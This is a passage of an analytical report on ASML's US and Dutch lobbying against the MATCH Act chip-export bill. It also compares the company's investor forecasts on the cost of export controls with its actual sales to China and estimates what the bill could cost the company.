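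The subsidiary reported contacting both houses of Congress and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and Treasury. It also contacted the White House science office and the US standards institute. Four of its own lobbyists made these contacts. One of them, Melodie Ha, had been a senior staff member in the House.

These contacts covered the CHIPS for America Act, the US chip subsidy law, as well as the MATCH Act. The form lists the same agencies for both, so it does not show whether ASML lobbied the Defense Department, for example, on export controls, subsidies or both. Companies also do not have to state on the form whether they support or oppose a bill. Public statements by Fouquet and Dassen make ASML's opposition to the MATCH Act clear enough, but the filing alone would also fit a company that wanted only to amend it. Companies report their spending as one rounded total for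 the period, so the filing does not show how much ASML spent on the MATCH Act and how much on other subjects it listed, such as Taiwanese tax treatment.

ASML also hires outside lobbying firms. The congress.wiki entry *ASML US, LLC* shows that one of them, OGR, reported about $280,000 across four filings for work on taxes, chip subsidies, trade and export controls. A second congress.wiki entry gives the same rounded figure for Alpine Group Partners, which lobbied on trade and export-control rules, the chip subsidy law and the budget. Alpine's lobbyists for ASML include Greg Walden, a former Republican congressman who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The filings are quarterly, so each firm received about $70,000 a quarter. Neither firm appears in ASML's advocacy table.

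These sums are small for a company that had €11.7 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2026. They probably understate ASML's influence, because its executives can reach senior officials without a hired lobbyist. Lutnick met them several times in 2026, although he used those meetings to accuse the company. Fouquet shared a stage with Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg in November.

### The Hague

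ASML lists lobbying registrations in the EU, the US and Germany, but none in the Netherlands. Most public information about its contacts with Dutch ministers comes from letters and answers to parliament, which contain little about the 2023 rules.

Wennink said ASML had no seat at the 2023 talks, and the company waited for the exact definition of the controlled machines. Both facts suggest that it did not settle the final terms with ministers. Officials probably asked ASML about its machines before deciding which models to control, but neither the company's statements nor the ministers' answers describe such a conversation.

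Ministers have kept these contacts confidential since. In 2024 MPs asked when Dutch and US officials had discussed licences for ASML's spare parts, and how those talks had affected the decision to tighten the rules. The minister declined to discuss conversations with foreign partners, according to answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house.

In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, a July 2026 letter about the suspected EUV machine, Sjoerdsma (2026) wrote that the cabinet has "good and regular contact" with chip companies and keeps compliance with export controls under discussion, but does not comment publicly on individual companies. Sjoerdsma added that Dutch authorities had no cause for enforcement action at the time, which gives ASML's denial some support, but the minister would not say whether Washington had shared any evidence.

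The Dutch government publishes some of its correspondence with ASML. *Investeringen in ondernemingsklimaat microchipsector* (2024), from the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, is a five-page letter to the company from March 2024 about investment in the business climate for the chip industry. The state wants ASML to grow in the Netherlands and also decides which of its machines may be exported, but it is far less open about its dealings with the company on exports than on growth.

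### The 2026 campaign against the MATCH Act

ASML's documented part in the campaign is its US lobbying and the public arguments of Fouquet and Dassen. The Dutch government did much more of the visible campaigning and had its own reasons for doing so.

In June, Sjoerdsma told parliament why the cabinet objected to the MATCH Act (*Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, 2026). The main objection was that the US would be making rules for exports from other countries. The Netherlands also follows the EU's regulation on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), under which the government treats all countries alike and judges each application separately. The MATCH Act would instead have it refuse a whole country. Sjoerdsma added that such broad measures could cut chip companies' revenue and weaken their market position.

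ASML shares the cabinet's economic reason for opposing the ban, but not its objection to foreign rule-making. If the Dutch government chose to adopt the same ban itself, that objection would disappear, but ASML would lose the same sales. The cabinet overruled the company's commercial interest in 2023 and again in 2024, so it is not simply ASML's advocate.

The distinction has become harder to see as the campaign has grown. *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026) reports that Sjoerdsma said in December, "Our companies decide for themselves which countries they do and do not export to." The EUV ban shows that Dutch policy does not leave that decision to companies.

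Jetten, Sjoerdsma and the Dutch foreign minister all raised the bill during the royal couple's visit to the US, before Sjoerdsma returned to Washington in June. He told the ANP news agency that export control works best "when countries cooperate out of conviction", according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). He also said it was a matter of "the core of our economy and our earning capacity".

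The same month, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains. The cabinet hoped this concession would convince Congress that the country was a reliable partner and that further limits on ASML were unnecessary, Darroch reported. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* was more critical of the approach, observing that The Hague had sent a delegation to lobby instead of applying pressure of its own.

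In September Jetten was still "confident" of a deal with Trump, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (2026). The bill then gained support in Washington after reports of a suspected Chinese spy with links to the chip company Nvidia, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The same article quotes the Dutch foreign ministry calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) described the Dutch position in November as a formal rejection.

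Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". But he also said the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass, Quell reported. The next day Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said he would raise it with Trump at the G20 summit, according to *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026).

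By then the Dutch government had more European support than in the first dispute over ASML. The European Commission also objected to the bill. Sjoerdsma expected consequences for all of Europe, not only the Netherlands, and said that was why Dutch ministers were coordinating with the Commission. Jetten also sought support from French president Emmanuel Macron in Paris. The Commission has its own interest in resisting US rules for European exports, and the bill would also affect chip-equipment makers in Germany and elsewhere, so its objection does not show that ASML's lobbying in Brussels worked.

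In early December the Dutch parliament wrote directly to Congress, warning that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). That is close to Fouquet's argument about keeping China a generation behind. Members of parliament may have taken the argument from ASML, but he had made it so publicly that they could have heard it without being lobbied.

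Jetten announced on 4 December that the cabinet would send its own letter. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026) reported that he called the bill "extraordinarily unwise" and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements. On 7 December, with a vote due before the end of the month, Sjoerdsma was preparing to cut short a visit to Qatar and spend two days lobbying in Washington.

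## What ASML told investors the controls would cost, and what happened

ASML has warned governments for years that tighter controls would do harm, but it told investors that each new control would cost the company little. Between March 2023 and December 2024, it published six short statements on changes to Dutch or US rules and licences, each with a forecast of the financial effect.

### Six forecasts

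| Statement | Near-term effect | Effect on longer-term scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Not material for 2023 | Not material |
| June 2023 | Not material for 2023 | Not material |
| October 2023 | Not material for 2023; ASML's view of 2024 already included the controls | Not material for 2025 or 2030, but the regional split of machine sales would probably change |
| January 2024 | Not material for 2023 | Not mentioned |
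| September 2024 | None for 2024 | None |
| December 2024 | No direct material effect in 2024; effect on 2025 within existing guidance | None expected |

Some of these assurances were less informative than others. In October 2023 ASML expected a different regional split "in the medium to long term" but did not say which regions would gain or lose. When the Dutch government withdrew part of a licence, ASML reassured investors on 1 January 2024 about the financial year that had ended the day before, but gave no forecast for the new one.

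On 2 December 2024 ASML (2024) said it was still assessing the new US rule. Later that day it added that any effect on 2025 would fall within its October guidance, Fortune (2024) reported. In that guidance ASML (2024) forecast total net sales of €30–35 billion for 2025, a range wide enough to include a large loss of sales. Finance chief Roger Dassen expected China to account for about 20% of 2025 sales.

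A company can also lose sales without a "material" effect, which in financial reporting means one large enough to matter to an investor's decision. Dassen said in January 2024 that the Dutch and US controls would affect 10–15% of ASML's sales in China. ASML sold €6.4 billion of machines there in 2023, so that share would be €0.6–1 billion, or at most about 3.5% of the company's total sales that year.

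### Why ASML expected so little effect

In March 2023 ASML explained that its longer-term scenarios rested mainly on worldwide demand and technology trends, "rather than on detailed location assumptions". ASML gave the same reason in June, and by December 2024 it had reduced the argument to the number of wafers the world needs. The reasoning is easier to test when written out:

ASML's sales = wafers made worldwide × lithography spending per wafer × ASML's share of that spending

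Controls on China need not change how many wafers the world needs. If a Chinese factory cannot get a machine, a factory in Taiwan or the US can make the wafers instead, and it will probably buy the machine from ASML. Controls may even increase the number of machines used to make those wafers, because countries that want their own supply build factories that the market does not need. ASML has projected that 5–10% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2030 will exist for geopolitical reasons, according to *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026) by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre. The EUV ban probably also increased the number of machines needed per wafer inside China, where factories need more immersion exposures to make advanced chips.

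The reasoning can fail at the third term, because if Chinese factories keep making the wafers with Chinese machines, ASML loses the sale even though world demand stays the same. The first term could also shrink for some years, since a replacement factory takes time to build and may never be built, given the thin margins on mature chips. Servicing is a separate problem because the machines to be serviced are already in Chinese factories and cannot move to meet new demand elsewhere.

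ASML's reasoning was therefore sound enough for the 2023 and 2024 controls, which still let most Chinese chipmakers buy its older immersion machines, but it is much weaker for a ban on all immersion machines.

### China's share of sales

ASML's regional figures cover net system sales, the revenue from machines alone. Its 20% forecasts refer to total net sales, which include servicing and upgrades. In 2024, China made up 41% of net system sales but 36% of total net sales.

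The annual figures below come from ASML's yearly results. The last column multiplies the first two, so it is approximate.

| Period | Net system sales | China's share | Machine sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €15.4 billion | 14% | €2.2 billion |
| 2023 | €21.9 billion | 29% | €6.4 billion |
| 2024 | €21.8 billion | 41% | €8.9 billion |
| 2025 | €24.5 billion | 33% | €8.1 billion |
| First quarter 2026 | €6.3 billion | 19% | €1.2 billion |
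| Second quarter 2026 | €6.6 billion | 14% | €0.9 billion |
| Third quarter 2026 | €8.4 billion | about 23% | €1.9 billion |

China's share swings widely between quarters. It was 47% in the third quarter of 2024 and 42% a year later, according to ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China*. The Takshashila Institution noted that it fell from 36% in the last quarter of 2025 to 19% in the first quarter of 2026. It fell to 14% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

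China's share of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter of 2026, about 23%, is an inference. The Chinese financial news site 中财网 reported in *ASML 26Q3业绩爆表 光刻机供不应求扩产再提速* (2026) that ASML's revenue from mainland China rose 109.5% in one quarter. ASML (2026) reported second-quarter net system sales of €6.56 billion, and China's 14% share of that was about €0.92 billion. An increase of 109.5% gives €1.93 billion. Third-quarter total net sales were €11.66 billion, including €3.29 billion from servicing and upgrades, according to 凤凰网's *订单谈到2030年，国际巨头，业绩爆发* (2026). That leaves €8.37 billion for machines, of which €1.93 billion is about 23%.

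The reported jump is plausible, but it mostly reflects a very weak second quarter. Machine sales to China were still lower than in the third quarter of 2025, when they were about €2.3 billion.

ASML's 2026 forecast now depends on large fourth-quarter sales to China. In July ASML (2026) still expected China to supply about 20% of total net sales, and it repeated the figure in October. With guidance of €44–45 billion, that is €8.8–9.0 billion. Machine sales to China reached only about €4 billion in the first nine months. If servicing there brings in €1.3 billion over the year, as it did in 2024, ASML has to sell China at least €3.5 billion of machines between October and December, close to a third of all the machine sales it expects in the quarter. It would need to sell less if "about 20%" turned out to mean 18%. Chinese customers have a reason to take delivery before Congress acts, but ordinary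 delivery schedules could also produce high fourth-quarter sales.

### Controls and other causes

ASML's machine sales to China quadrupled between 2022 and 2024, while the Dutch and US governments were tightening the rules. ASML attributes the surge to a backlog, according to *Lithography systems* from the German technology news site heise online. The company says it "underserved" China before 2022 and delivered many orders from that period later. By this explanation, the surge would have ended even without controls.

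Stockpiling would have produced much the same curve, because a chipmaker that expects a ban buys early and orders less afterwards. In October 2025 Dassen dismissed concerns about stockpiling, according to the financial news site Parameter. But CSIS found evidence of it in China's 7-nanometre chips, and Chinese buyers could anticipate each rule months ahead. Both causes probably contributed. Separating them would require knowing when Chinese customers placed their orders, and ASML's quarterly releases do not break orders down by country.

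Weaker demand elsewhere also raised China's share. ASML's machine sales outside China fell from about €15.6 billion in 2023 to €12.8 billion in 2024. If those sales had held steady, China's share in 2024 would have been about 36% instead of 41%.

The same weakness led ASML to cut its guidance in October 2024. It had projected 2025 sales of €30–40 billion, and it lowered the top of that range by €5 billion. ASML reported quarterly orders of just €2.6 billion. Intel had put its planned German factory on hold in September, and Samsung was delaying its plant in Taylor, Texas. Both are large customers for advanced machines. Export controls may have contributed to the lower forecast for China, but they do not explain the delays in Germany and Texas.

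The forecast for China turned out to be too low. Twenty per cent of the forecast €30–35 billion in total sales would have been €6–7 billion, but ASML sold €8.1 billion of machines to China in 2025. Those machines alone made up a quarter of its total net sales. If servicing revenue from China stayed at its 2024 level, China accounted for about €9.4 billion, or 29% of the total.

ASML (2026) reported in January that its total net sales for 2025 were €32.7 billion, still near the middle of the guidance. Customers outside China therefore bought nearly €3 billion less than the middle of the guidance implied, and higher sales to China made up the difference. The December 2024 controls may have prevented some sales, but sales to China far exceeded the forecast despite them.

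Something similar is happening in 2026. In October 2025 ASML (2025) warned that sales to China would fall significantly the following year, though it expected total sales to be no lower than in 2025. The lower end of its first sales guidance for 2026 was €34 billion. ASML (2026) raised that to €36 billion in April, €43 billion in July and €44 billion in October, while still forecasting that China would account for about 20% of sales. A fifth of the lower end has therefore risen from €6.8 billion to €8.8 billion. If that forecast holds, China's share of sales will shrink as ASML predicted, but China will buy only about 5% less than in 2025, a much smaller fall than the first guidance implied.

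The company-wide forecasts have also held. In November 2022 ASML projected sales of €44–60 billion for 2030, and it now expects to reach the bottom of that range four years early, mainly because of AI investment. This boom makes it hard to say what the controls cost, because ASML might have sold even more without them. The forecasts also excluded EUV machines that China might have bought, since the ban was already in place when ASML made its projections.

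### What the MATCH Act puts at risk

ASML expects €8.8–9.0 billion in sales from China in 2026, which is a reasonable upper limit on its direct losses in one year at current sales. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), drawing on the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, puts the figure at up to $9 billion. That is about €7.8 billion at $1.15 to the euro, close enough to suggest that the estimate covers nearly all of ASML's Chinese business.

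The actual loss should be smaller, because the Senate bill exempts existing foreign-owned factories and does not automatically bar all dry DUV machines. ASML records each sale by where the machine is delivered, so its Chinese sales include deliveries to foreign-owned factories in China.

ASML could also sell some of the machines from cancelled Chinese orders to other waiting customers. It has warned that planned supply will not meet demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI* (2026). Its contract liabilities, which are largely advance payments from customers, rose from €3.37 billion at the start of 2026 to €9.3 billion, 虎嗅网's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026) reported.

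How much this helps depends on which machines are scarce. ASML can make around 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion machines in 2026, and plans to increase both numbers by 30% in 2027. ASML cannot build another EUV machine with a free place on the immersion line, and a Taiwanese or Korean chipmaker may not want the older immersion models that China buys. Still, 中财网 reported that immersion sales rose by 17 machines in the third quarter, with strong orders from the US, Taiwan and South Korea, so there are other buyers.

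Servicing is harder to replace. IO+ puts the servicing revenue usually cited as at risk at $1–1.5 billion, which fits the €1.3 billion implied by ASML's 2024 results. A rough sum for a complete ban is then:

annual loss = servicing in China + machine sales to China × share that ASML cannot resell

Assuming €1.1 billion for servicing and €7.8 billion for machines, ASML would lose only the servicing, about 2.5% of 2026 sales, if it could resell every machine at the same price. If it could resell half, it would lose €5 billion, or 11%. If it could resell none, it would lose the full 20%. The servicing compromise reported in December would reduce each loss by the value of the servicing the US allowed.

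JPMorgan analysts' estimates were close to the middle case. They estimated that the act would leave ASML's 2028 revenue 10% lower than projected and earnings per share about 12% lower, according to Pascoe (2026), in *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*. Earnings would fall further than revenue because costs such as research, which ASML put at about €1.2 billion for the third quarter of 2026, do not shrink with Chinese orders. In JPMorgan's worst case, ASML would lose up to half its revenue from servicing immersion machines in China, and Chinese demand for less advanced equipment would fall by about a third. Pascoe also writes that ASML earns around half its revenue in China, but ASML forecasts 20%, and the annual share peaked at 36% in 2024.

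None of these sums includes the cost of Chinese retaliation. IO+ reported that China adopted decrees in 2026 threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could face such penalties if it stopped servicing machines under contract. Beijing could also restrict exports of raw materials, which would hurt ASML's sales well beyond China.

### Warnings to governments, reassurance to investors

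In January 2023, Wennink warned that a cutoff would push China to build its own machines. Two months later, ASML told investors that new Dutch controls would not materially affect its scenarios, which ran to 2030. The two positions are compatible because Wennink was warning about a broad cutoff, while the controls covered only the newest immersion models. ASML could also expect any Chinese rival to take longer than seven years. The AI Futures Project's forecast of commercial Chinese-made immersion machines in the mid-2030s would support that expectation. However, Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, told Zhang that the market could change significantly between 2028 and 2030.

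ASML's two arguments conflict when applied to the MATCH Act. In its reasoning about wafers, ASML assumes that it keeps its share of the world's lithography spending, but Fouquet's main objection to the bill is that a ban would create competitors who take that share away. If Fouquet is right, investors should not assume that sales elsewhere will replace the demand ASML loses in China. Some already seem worried. 虎嗅网 linked sharp falls in chip-equipment shares in 2026 to reports of Chinese progress, first in immersion machines and then at the memory maker CXMT, and to doubts about whether ASML is as irreplaceable as its share price implies.

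ASML has not openly contradicted itself on this point. Dassen gave reporters his October warning about Chinese competitors just after the quarterly results, so investors could read it too. On the earnings call the same day, Fouquet said new Chinese factories would support demand in 2027 and beyond. He was forecasting what ASML could sell if the rules allow it, and investors need to read that forecast together with Dassen's warning.

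ASML's full order book reassures shareholders but makes its political position more awkward, because the bill's sponsors could use it to argue that stopping sales to China would cost the company least now. Fouquet avoids this problem when he makes his case to governments. He talks mainly about what China would do next and the supply of ordinary chips, and says little about ASML's own revenue. The Dutch cabinet does cite lost revenue, so the sponsors' argument would work better against it.

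When ASML raised its guidance in July 2026, it gave no estimate of what the act would cost it. It plans to update its longer-term outlook on 10 June 2027. If the act becomes law before the end of 2026 and the Netherlands gets no extension, the 150 days will run out by the end of May, before that update.
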